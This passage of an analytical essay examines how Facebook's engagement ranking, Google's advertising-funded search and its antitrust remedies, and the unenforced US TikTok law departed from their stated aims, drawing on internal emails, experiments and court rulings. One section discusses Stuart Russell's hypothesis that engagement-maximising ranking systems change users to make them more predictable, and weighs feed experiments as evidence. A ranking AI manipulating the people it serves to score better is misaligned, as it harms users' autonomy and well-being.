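Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced it in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family, and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to one another, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall.

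The company had another reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and nobody inside the company was sure why. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found training videos and memos that presented the change as a way to reverse this decline. The two aims were compatible in theory because, as one employee said in a training video, people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

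The way staff chose the weights suggests that the second aim strongly influenced the formula. They had just over a month to choose them. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, but the eventual formula did not match the answers very well. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback would encourage people to post again. This was a sensible way to measure what keeps a social network busy, but it had little to do with whether readers were better off for seeing a post.

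The change worked fairly well as a remedy for declining activity. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent on News Feed among the things that rose. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but many told the company in surveys during the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

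### What the ranking came to favour

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed post mocking things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its pieces on self-care and animals had difficulty reaching readers. Peretti had an interest in complaining, because the change had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic, but Facebook's researchers still investigated. In November they found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Other staff found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

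Politicians noticed the change too, according to an April 2019 report by Facebook researchers on what parties in several European countries had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". Some parties claimed to have shifted their policy positions as well as their tone, a much bigger claim that rests on their word.

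Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so outside evidence from Poland is useful. Dominik Batorski, of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined Polish parties' public posts for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative messages were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of messages had done well before. But the main opposition party had turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski could count only official pages, and much of the political fighting happened elsewhere. The data are better evidence that Facebook changed the incentive than that the parties changed their behaviour in response.

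The American evidence is even weaker. Researchers found that in autumn 2018, posts by local Republican parties began to get more engagement than posts by local Democratic parties on Facebook, but not on Twitter (UPI, 2022). Facebook had announced its ranking change months earlier, in January, and one of the researchers told Engadget that they could not say what had caused the shift without seeing the algorithm.

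Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is very likely true, but the company's researchers had not claimed otherwise. They had complained about an incentive to be negative, which can exist whether or not Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. Zuckerberg added that pushing angry content for profit would be illogical because advertisers do not want to appear beside it. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021) denied on the company's behalf that it ignored inconvenient research, and wrote that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that made them worse than the problem. The internal record of the fixes allows a partial check of this last claim.

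### The fixes that staff proposed

The clearest case is the angry-face emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, traced the emoji's weight in the feed's ranking. From 2017 Facebook counted each of its five newer reactions as five likes, reasoning that choosing one took more effort and so showed a stronger response. The website Techdirt criticised the Post for dwelling on anger when love and laughter got the same bonus. That is a fair point about motive, since nobody seems to have set out to reward anger in particular.

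By 2019, however, the company's data scientists knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. That July, staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers stopped the plan at the last minute, apparently because they didn't want to treat one emotion differently from another. Staff raised it again later that year, without success. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 points, then cut the angry reaction to zero in September. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

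That last result is unsurprising, because angry reactions were a small part of Facebook's activity and were concentrated on its worst posts. According to a 2020 document, people clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks came to about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion for likes.

Other repairs risked lowering MSI. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", boosted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to her memo of the meeting, which Hagey and Horwitz quote,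 he was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had told the public that engagement might have to fall for the sake of well-being. Now anyone proposing to improve what people saw had to show that the change would not lower the engagement score. This is close to what Winner meant by reverse adaptation, because MSI had been the means and was now treated as the end. By then the score was not serving Facebook's commercial aims especially well either, since the ranking team had concluded in early 2019 that optimising for it no longer made people visit more often.

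The company made a similar trade-off with a model trained on users' judgements of which posts were good or bad for the world. As Narayanan recounts, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version.

Staff also had trouble predicting what a fix would do. In 2020 they cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. In the worked example above, with the comment weight left at 30, this cut lowers the article's score from 1.75 to 1.61 and the photograph's to about 1.02, so the article still ranks higher. Narayanan suspects that the cut made matters worse by giving posts that start arguments an even larger relative advantage, though he says nobody outside the company can know. Penalties for bad posts also sometimes failed because Facebook had set no upper limit on scores. The average post scored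 a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after a penalty halved its score.

### Whether ranking changes the people who use it

So far the argument has taken users' tastes as given. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, claims more broadly that ranking for engagement changes users in ways that make them more predictable. A ranker does well when it correctly predicts clicks. Its predictions can improve because it learns more about a person or because the person becomes more predictable, and a program that maximises clicks over a long enough period could exploit either.

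The 2018 formula does not obviously work this way. It scored each post by how the user was likely to respond to it at the time, and gave no credit for how the post might later change the user's habits. Testing could still produce the effect. Engineers try a change on a random group and keep it if that group opens the app more often, so they would tend to keep changes that make using the app more of a habit, even if they did not intend this and the software was not designed to do it.

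Experiments on feeds have mostly measured political attitudes and emotions, but they still bear on whether ranking changes people at all.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the tweets ordinarily vary), and the gap for political tweets was 0.75. When users rated how much they wanted to see each tweet, they scored the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets people respond to are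 therefore a poor guide to what they say they want to see about politics.

Ranking by stated preference also has a drawback. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets this way, anger and partisan hostility fell, but the hostility fell almost entirely because users had screened out attacks on their own side. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The audit also captured each feed at only one moment, so it cannot show that anybody changed.

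Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, altered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days of observation, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. This lasted a week, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

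On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift to about three years of the long-run trend in American partisan feeling, but both ranges of uncertainty come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first). Oddly, removing 91 per cent of the hostile posts shifted feelings about as much as adding 23 per cent. The changes also affected how much anger and sadness users reported while scrolling, but the researchers detected no emotional difference after the experiment ended.

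The largest test on Facebook itself, however, found that a chronological feed had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party. Guess and colleagues (2023), in a collaboration with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users this feed around the 2020 American election and measured hostility at intervals from two weeks to three months after the start. Meta's defenders can reasonably cite this study as the best direct evidence about the company's own product.

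Critics reply that the ranked feed used for comparison was unusual, because Facebook took dozens of measures to demote content before and after that election. And, as Milli and colleagues point out, an experiment on individual users does not change which posts are written. A Facebook user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts that politicians and publishers have learned to write for the ranked feed everyone else uses.

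A further reply, now supported by experimental evidence, is that switching a feed off may come too late. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after the ranking stopped.

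This asymmetry makes the 2020 result much less reassuring, since Guess and colleagues studied only people whose ranking was switched off. It does not overturn that result, because the new experiment was run on a different platform with a different owner, and even there the researchers detected no effect on which party people supported.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to the loop Russell has in mind. The researchers compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with those expressed in posts by accounts they followed and in posts the ranking promoted. The followed accounts' posts matched people's own values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the promoted posts ran slightly against them (−0.15), and more so for Democrats. A possible explanation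 is that people reply to posts to disagree with them. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it, and argue with those too. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally.

These experiments give some support to the first half of Russell's claim, because a few weeks of ranking on X changed whom people followed and some of what they thought. They leave the second half open. A proper test would assign people to ranked and unranked feeds for several months and compare how accurately a model could predict each group's behaviour. The platforms have the data to do this. The people who write the posts, such as the party workers in Poland and Spain, have described most plainly how ranking changed their own conduct.

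### What Meta could not change and what it chose not to

Facebook changed its feed even though publishers depended on it for traffic. In the first half of 2018 the news site Topix lost 53 per cent of its traffic, Breitbart lost 46 per cent and BuzzFeed lost 13 per cent. Facebook had warned publishers that this might happen. Its own dependence on advertisers later held it back. They paid for users' attention and provided nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020.

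Political pressure made a neutral-looking formula attractive, since almost any adjustment would hurt some party. Senior Republicans met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new ranking. Most Polish parties disliked it, but the far-right Confederation did not. The head of its social media team credited Facebook with about 70 per cent of the party's success in entering parliament. When Facebook employees discussed whether extreme parties were getting an advantage, one objected that all the parties were legal. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the American government in 2019 as an example of regulatory capture, but the total does not show what the money bought. A more basic problem was that legislators cannot judge whether a fault is worth fixing if they do not know it exists. A German member of the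 European Parliament called it "startling" that Facebook had never disclosed the parties' complaints.

Inside the company, ranking itself had become hard to question. An employee who gave a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" said that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote the same presentation in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* as evidence that people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off. Returning to a chronological feed would therefore have been expensive for the company, and it is doubtful that it would have helped people who follow hundreds of accounts.

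Facebook could have dealt with the angry face by cutting its weight in July 2019, when staff first proposed it, and the later cut did the company no measurable harm. Under the sixth question applied to each case here, the delay therefore counts as neglect or excessive caution. Downstream MSI is a better candidate for escape, because Facebook saw the gap and Zuckerberg declined to close it for fear of reducing engagement. Even so, the company had wanted engagement from the formula all along. The feed departed much further from the aim Facebook announced in January 2018 than from the aim in its internal memos.

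It is unclear how much engagement Facebook would have lost by thoroughly repairing its feed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of time, likes or reshares when they moved hostile posts down, which suggests that Facebook could have done much more. But their sample of 1,256 people was too small to detect a fall of, say, half a per cent, which would matter a great deal to a company with almost three billion users.

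Meta did have one problem that willingness alone would not have solved, which was measuring the harm to politics. It tests changes by comparing users who receive them with users who do not, and this works when a change affects only the users who receive it. If a ranking change makes a country's politics nastier, it affects both groups because they live in the same country. Narayanan concludes that such experiments cannot measure this kind of harm even in principle. Facebook learned about the harm in 2019 by sending researchers to talk to political parties, which gave it testimony but no number to weigh against a fall in engagement.

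## Google Search: how a business its founders distrusted became one that others rely on

Google's founders were more open about their intentions than Facebook, which announced one aim for its feed and discussed another internally. While they were still doctoral students at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page (1998) described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* and explained in an appendix why advertising was a bad way to fund a search engine. Google went on to earn most of its money from advertising, and to pay phone makers and browser developers billions of dollars a year to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal declined to ban those payments, largely because a ban would harm the firms that receive them.

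### The warning of 1998

The prototype ranked pages partly by PageRank, which treats links to a page somewhat like academic citations, as a sign of its importance. One of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine paid to show phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

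The founders worried most about hidden bias. OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its search results, which caused an uproar, and it was no longer a viable search engine. But they thought the market would probably tolerate subtler bias, such as a search engine slightly raising the scores of friendly companies.

Advertising also gave a company a reason not to improve its search engine. Brin and Page had noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. They admitted that some advertisers, such as those with something genuinely new to sell, would always be willing to pay, but concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

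Google's founders started a company and accepted advertising, but they kept the people who ranked results apart from the people who sold ads. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) recalls how Google overtook AltaVista, Lycos and other search engines with its clean page and ten useful links. By January 2007, the journalist John Battelle was rereading the founders' 1998 appendix, partly because he kept seeing more ads in Google's results (*For What It's Worth*, 2007).

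Google then used its advertising revenue to buy default placement on phones and browsers. This brought more searches, which meant more advertisements and more data for improving the results. According to Judge Amit Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, advertising revenue grew by at least 20 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018. It rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. Sales staff had quotas that assumed growth, and investors expected it too.

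### The search-revenue emergency of 2019

Growth fell short in early 2019, and on 1 February Google's finance staff asked the search team to raise its target by a few million daily desktop users in the United States and Germany, to match the assumptions behind the sales quotas. Three senior people in search responded to the request in an email thread that the Justice Department later used as a trial exhibit (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019). Shashi Thakur wrote that no change to the product would produce a chosen number of users, and added, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

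Nick Fox compared Google to a factory in which the advertising team was responsible for the price of the goods and the search team for the quantity. He thought the advertising managers felt that the search team was not doing its share. He preferred the search team's approach, and said the advertising team's methods had produced two and a half screens of ads on mobile phones, along with strong revenue growth.

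The disagreement was about what to count. The company had drafted a goal of raising commercial searches by 2 per cent that year, but improving a search engine can reduce the number of searches. Suppose people bring Google 1,000 tasks a day and need three searches for each. If better results cut that to an average of two and a half, searches fall from 3,000 to 2,500, and Google has 500 fewer chances to show advertisements. Searches return to 3,000 only if people bring 20 per cent more tasks. Thakur believed that they eventually would, because a useful engine attracts more use, but he could not promise it within the year. Brin and Page had seen the same conflict between better results and advertising in the case of the airline's missing homepage.

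On 5 February the advertising managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency. The announcement gave three causes: slow growth in searches, late launches of features that raise revenue, and weak spending by some advertisers (Fisher and Dischler, 2019). Engineers from search and from Chrome, Google's browser, had to find out why searches had slowed. Early the next morning Ben Gomes, the head of search, told Fox and Thakur that "we are getting too close to the money".

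The pressure continued after the emergency ended in March. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, praised the engineers' work as "heroic" but warned that the year's plan was still heading for "a bad miss". Gomes drafted a reply saying that his team could easily increase the number of searches by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spell correction. He showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it.

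By the end of April the argument had moved to Chrome. Seven months earlier, the browser's team had changed its address bar in a way that users liked but that reduced searches, and the advertising team wanted the change undone. In the thread ending with Dischler (2019), Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, objected that everyone agreed the old version was worse for users, and that some people who tested it had thought it was a bug. He offered other changes that would increase searches. Jerry Dischler, of the advertising team, answered on 3 May that these would not be enough to meet the quarter's target. The thread ends without a decision after he asked whether to look again at restoring the old version, though he was uneasy about staff hearing that this was happening "because the Ads team needs revenue".

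Sabharwal also conceded that if his team had known the better address bar would reduce searches, they probably would not have launched it until they had other changes to offset the loss. Requiring such offsets is a bigger concession than giving up one feature, because an improvement for users now had to come with something that protected search volume. This condition, similar to the one Zuckerberg set on repairs to Facebook's feed, is a mild case of reverse adaptation.

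### Two accounts of the emails

At the 2023 trial, government lawyers used the emails to argue that advertising managers had drawn the search team into their work, while Google claimed that the team cared only about users. *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (The Star, 2023), a Bloomberg report, includes Google's reply that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results. Gomes testified that he had written in frustration at six in the morning and had never liked counting searches. He said that turning off spell correction was something "we would never do". He and Raghavan had met afterwards and agreed to replace the search count with a measure based on groups of searches.

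The technology writer Ed Zitron argues in *In Response To Google* that this defence avoids the issue. He quotes Dischler's testimony that search and advertising were like church and state, because the search team took no data from the advertising team when ranking results. Zitron replies that managers can put pressure on a team without giving it data. The two claims are compatible, and the emails support both. Google seems to have kept advertising data out of the ranking, but it did not keep revenue targets away from the people responsible for search.

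Zitron also suspects that a ranking update in March 2019 undid earlier improvements. The analytics firm Sistrix found that 75 per cent of the sites that gained from it had lost out in 2018. Google calls the suspicion baseless. Correcting earlier mistakes would have produced much the same figure, and none of the emails Zitron cites links the update to revenue. He makes a better case for his broader claim that the advertising side could make demands of the search side. Gomes left his post about a year after the emergency, and Raghavan came to run both sides.

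The 1998 prediction has come only partly true. Mehta found that Google had the best search engine in the industry, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent bias against users. The emails show more pressure over the number of searches and the space for advertisements than over the order of the unpaid links.

### How others adapted

Once a high place in Google's results brought in customers, website owners had reason to design pages for the ranking software as well as for readers. A trade called search engine optimisation developed to help them. Its newspapers and analysts were publishing theories about Google's March 2019 update within days. Google in turn built defences against sites that tried to trick it.

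Publishers had less room to bargain. By 2020 Google handled 89 per cent of American searches, so a publisher that blocked its crawler, the program that reads pages for the index, would lose nearly all its visitors from search. Blocking a small rival's crawler would lose it very few. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case argued that publishers therefore had every incentive to allow Google's crawler and block its competitors', which would make the competitors' results worse. Since 2024 Google has also put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, on its results pages, and publishers that dislike how Google uses their articles still need it to list them.

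Browser and phone makers depend on Google for cash. In 2021 Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion, about 18 per cent of its advertising revenue. Mehta's ruling, the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, puts the payment to Apple alone at an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of American searches went through the default settings covered by Google's contracts with these partners.

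A rival with a worse search engine cannot easily outbid Google to be a browser's default. Suppose a browser's users make searches that would earn Google $100 million a year, and Google gives the browser half. A rival would earn only 60 cents for every dollar Google earns on the same searches, because its advertisements are less effective. If the browser made the rival its default, a third of users would switch back to Google, leaving the rival with $40 million in revenue. Even if the rival gave the browser all of it, the browser would receive less than the $50 million Google pays.

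A ban on Google's payments would change the amounts as follows. The last row assumes that the rival also shares half its revenue when Google can't bid.

| Rules and default engine | Browser receives | Google keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Payments allowed, Google is the default | $50 million | $50 million |
| Payments allowed, the rival is the default | At most $40 million | $33 million |
| Payments banned, Google is the default | Nothing | $100 million |
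| Payments banned, the rival is the default | $20 million | $33 million |

A ban gives the browser a reason to switch, as the government wanted. But the browser loses at least $30 million either way, and if it stays with Google for fear of annoying its users, Google gets a windfall.

The chief financial officer of Mozilla, the non-profit-backed maker of the Firefox browser, testified that lower payments might start a downward spiral that put Firefox out of business. Mozilla says in *The future of the web depends on getting this right* that it tried Yahoo as the default from 2014 to 2017 and learned that its users preferred Google. Apple's position is very different. Eddy Cue, its head of services, told the court that losing the money "just lets us do less". He also did not dispute that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

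### What the government asked for and what the judge refused

The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive default contracts. Google then proposed a three-year ban on exclusivity and nothing more. The government wanted much more, for up to ten years. Mehta's opinion of 2 September 2025 barred exclusive contracts, limited default deals to a year at a time and set a term of six years. He dealt with the government's main requests like this:

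| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Refused | Too weak a link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance; a risky separation |
| Sell Android, the phone operating system, if competition had not recovered in five years | Refused | No claim that owning Android had harmed competition |
| Ban payments to distributors | Refused for now | Likely harm to distributors and consumers |
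| Make users choose a search engine from a list | Refused | No evidence that it helps; courts should not design products |
| Share search data with rivals | Granted in part | Google's illegal contracts had helped it to gather the data |

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome mainly because Google had also earned its position by lawful means, such as better results. A further reason was Chrome's dependence on Google's infrastructure, without which he worried the browser would be "a shell of the product that it is today."

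Mehta's first reason for not banning the payments was the harm to firms that depended on them. He accepted that a ban could open the market and called the case for it sound. But Mozilla, Samsung, Motorola, the phone carriers and others had described what they would lose, from new browser features to subsidies that make phones cheaper. Mehta could not say which of these losses would happen, but he found the risk "far from small, which is reason enough not to proceed with the remedy". His second reason was harm to consumers. One study he cited modelled Bing as the default on desktop browsers and found that Google's share fell considerably, but that many people ended up with an engine they liked less and never changed it.

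Mehta's third reason was the arrival of AI competitors. He wrote that continued payments were "more palatable" than they would have been in 2024, because investors who had once avoided search were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with it. Nobody can be sure how he would have ruled if ChatGPT had not existed. Read literally, his opinion implies that he would still have refused to ban the payments, but he was weighing harm to distributors against harm to competition, and the new competitors made the harm to competition look smaller.

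Much of the evidence that stopping Google's payments would cause harm came from firms that wanted to keep the money. Their interest does not make the evidence false, and economists for both sides agreed that payments would probably fall at first. But by paying these firms, Google had created a group of witnesses against stopping the payments. They were in much the same position as an aircraft worker who defends an unneeded bomber, except that they made their case to a judge instead of a legislature.

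In a critique published at Harvard, Eugene Kimmelman objects that Mehta identified the payments as central to the monopoly and then left them in place. Techdirt's *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies* is more sympathetic, and treats the list of likely losses as a warning to reformers. Mehta mentioned a possible middle course, letting Google share revenue with distributors without requiring default placement in return, but the government had not proposed it and he had too little evidence to judge it. He said he would reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover.

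The case remains unresolved. Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains. In October Google asked the same court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it had simply competed well. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are also disputing compliance in the trial court, where Google says the enforcers are demanding measures beyond Mehta's order.

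### A change of plan or an escape

The simplest reading is that Brin and Page changed their minds. As students writing about an academic prototype, they had criticised advertising-funded search, but when they needed to pay for a company, they chose that business model and became extremely rich. On this reading, nothing forced them to keep it, and their change of opinion doesn't show that they lost control of the technology. This seems right as an account of the founders, who intended to sell advertisements by the time Google was selling them.

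The founders' later promise to keep search separate from advertising is a better test, since Google still professed it in 2019. The emails show managers putting pressure on that separation because the company's plans depended on growth. However, search executives objected, and by Gomes's account they got rid of the measure they disliked. That looks more like an internal disagreement than a lasting gap between intention and practice that Google could not afford to close.

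There is a stronger case that the default payments have escaped their overseer. They have not escaped Google, which wanted them and still does. But a court found that exclusive contracts built on the payments broke the law, accepted that banning the payments could help restore competition, and declined to ban them because too many other firms relied on them. Judge Mehta did order less disruptive remedies, and the appeals court may still impose a ban, which would be the first real test of Mozilla's forecast.

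## TikTok in the United States: a ban that was passed, upheld and not enforced

Judge Mehta left Google's payments in place partly because banning them would have hurt the firms that received them. Congress accepted that kind of harm in advance when it passed a law in 2024 requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its short-video app, TikTok, or close it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but the president declined to enforce it for a year, until ByteDance gave up most of its stake. ByteDance kept control of the app during that time, so any escape was from Congress's control rather than the operator's.

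### From the law to the joint venture

Many members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data about Americans or adjust what TikTok showed them. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 24 April 2024, gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. After that, an app store that carried TikTok or a company that hosted it risked a fine of $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion. The Act did not penalize users. It let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced.

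On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices thought the government had good reason to worry about the amount of personal data TikTok collected, and that the app's size helped to justify singling it out. Biden's officials said they would leave enforcement to the next administration, but TikTok wanted firmer assurances for its suppliers and cut off its American users late on 18 January. It began to restore the service around midday on the 19th, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement once he took office. The shutdown lasted roughly fourteen hours, which was too short to show how much harm losing the app would have done.

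Trump took office the next day and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He signed four more orders by the end of September, the last of which ran into January 2026. Since the Act allowed a single extension of 90 days, most of this delay had no basis in its text. Apple and Google, which had more to lose than TikTok if a later government enforced the Act, kept the app out of their American stores until 13 February 2025. They restored it after the Justice Department promised in writing not to penalise them. People who had already installed TikTok kept using it in the meantime.

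TikTok signed an agreement to form an American joint venture in December 2025, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported, and the venture took over the following month. The software company Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The Act treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners from a hostile country hold at least 20 per cent.

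### Who controls the recommendations now

The joint venture has day-to-day control over what Americans see on TikTok. It retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm using American users' data, and it decides what content to remove. Oracle keeps the algorithm on its servers. But ByteDance developed the algorithm and reportedly licenses it to the venture, and ByteDance's companies still run TikTok's advertising and online shopping in the United States.

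This fits awkwardly with the law. Under the Act, a qualifying sale must rule out any cooperation with the former owner on running a recommendation algorithm. One could argue that a company that licenses a copy and retrains it by itself is not cooperating with the former owner, or that Congress wrote the clause to prevent this sort of arrangement. The Act leaves the decision on whether a sale qualifies to the president, and Trump decided in September 2025 that this one did.

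The government has since relaxed an older rule that kept TikTok off federal employees' work devices. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridicules the legal reasoning that ByteDance no longer owns the app in the relevant sense. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) cites experts who conclude that the restrictions had always depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. That conclusion is to be expected from a Chinese state newspaper, but the Act did concern ownership and called for a change of owner. Without seeing the licence, outsiders cannot determine whether enough has changed.

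### Who defended the app, and whether it mattered

Many people stood to lose money if TikTok closed, and some depended on it for their livelihoods. The company told the courts that in a single month small firms would lose more than $1 billion in revenue and creators would lose almost $300 million in earnings. These are the company's estimates, and they leave out whatever people could have earned by moving to Instagram or YouTube.

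The political defence of these livelihoods went badly at first. In March 2024 TikTok used an in-app message to urge Americans to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. The House committee in charge of the bill approved it 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 a week later. Some members said the calls had confirmed their fears about what the app could do. TikTok and a group of creators then sued, and both lost in the Supreme Court.

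Mass dependence did not protect TikTok in Congress, even though every member had constituents who used the app. The protection came from Trump, who had himself tried to ban TikTok in 2020. By October 2024 he appeared to have changed his mind, and ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024) raised the question of what that meant for the election. The change has several explanations, which are hard to separate.

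One possible explanation for Trump's change of position is money. In March 2024, shortly before he spoke against a ban, Trump met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose trading firm held a large stake in ByteDance. Trump said that they had not discussed TikTok. The timing suggests that Yass may have influenced him, but no public evidence shows that he did.

Trump gave two other reasons. He said in 2024 that a ban would help Facebook, which he disliked. That December he said he had a soft spot for TikTok because he believed it had won him young voters. He had joined the app in June and quickly gained millions of followers. Trump's own statement in December is the best evidence that the app's audience changed the outcome. However, an audience on TikTok evidently did not oblige a politician to save it, since Biden's campaign opened an account in February 2024 and Biden signed the law two months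 later.

Trade is another possible explanation for the delay. In March 2025 Trump suggested that he might lower tariffs on China in return for a deal on TikTok. A sale seemed close in early April, but fell through when he announced large new tariffs and Beijing withheld its approval. Trade talks in Madrid that September produced the outline of the eventual deal, and Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reports that the Chinese government approved it. Bargaining explains the length of the delay much better than its start, because Trump had promised to rescue the app before he had any power over tariffs.

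So the app's defenders probably mattered mainly because one candidate thought they might vote for him. This is a weaker and more accidental form of political defence than the kind Winner described. A president who cared less about young voters could have enforced the Act on his first day, and the app stores had already complied. It is also hard to say that enforcement was too burdensome, as the definition of escape requires, because nobody with authority tried it for long enough to find out. Congress did little to insist on enforcement, perhaps more out of party loyalty than fear of TikTok's users.

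In July 2026 the White House announced that members of the Cabinet were opening TikTok accounts. *The Department of Labored Content* (Brickner-Wood, 2026) reports that the secretary of veterans affairs has posted football highlights and that the health secretary made his debut doing pull-ups and handling snakes. The Justice Department, which would have had to take the app stores to court to enforce the ban, also has an account.

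### What students would pay to be rid of it

Experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that many young people keep using apps they do not want to exist, although politicians tend to assume that people who keep using an app want it to exist. The numbers below come from their 2023 working paper, which covers more than 1,000 American college students.

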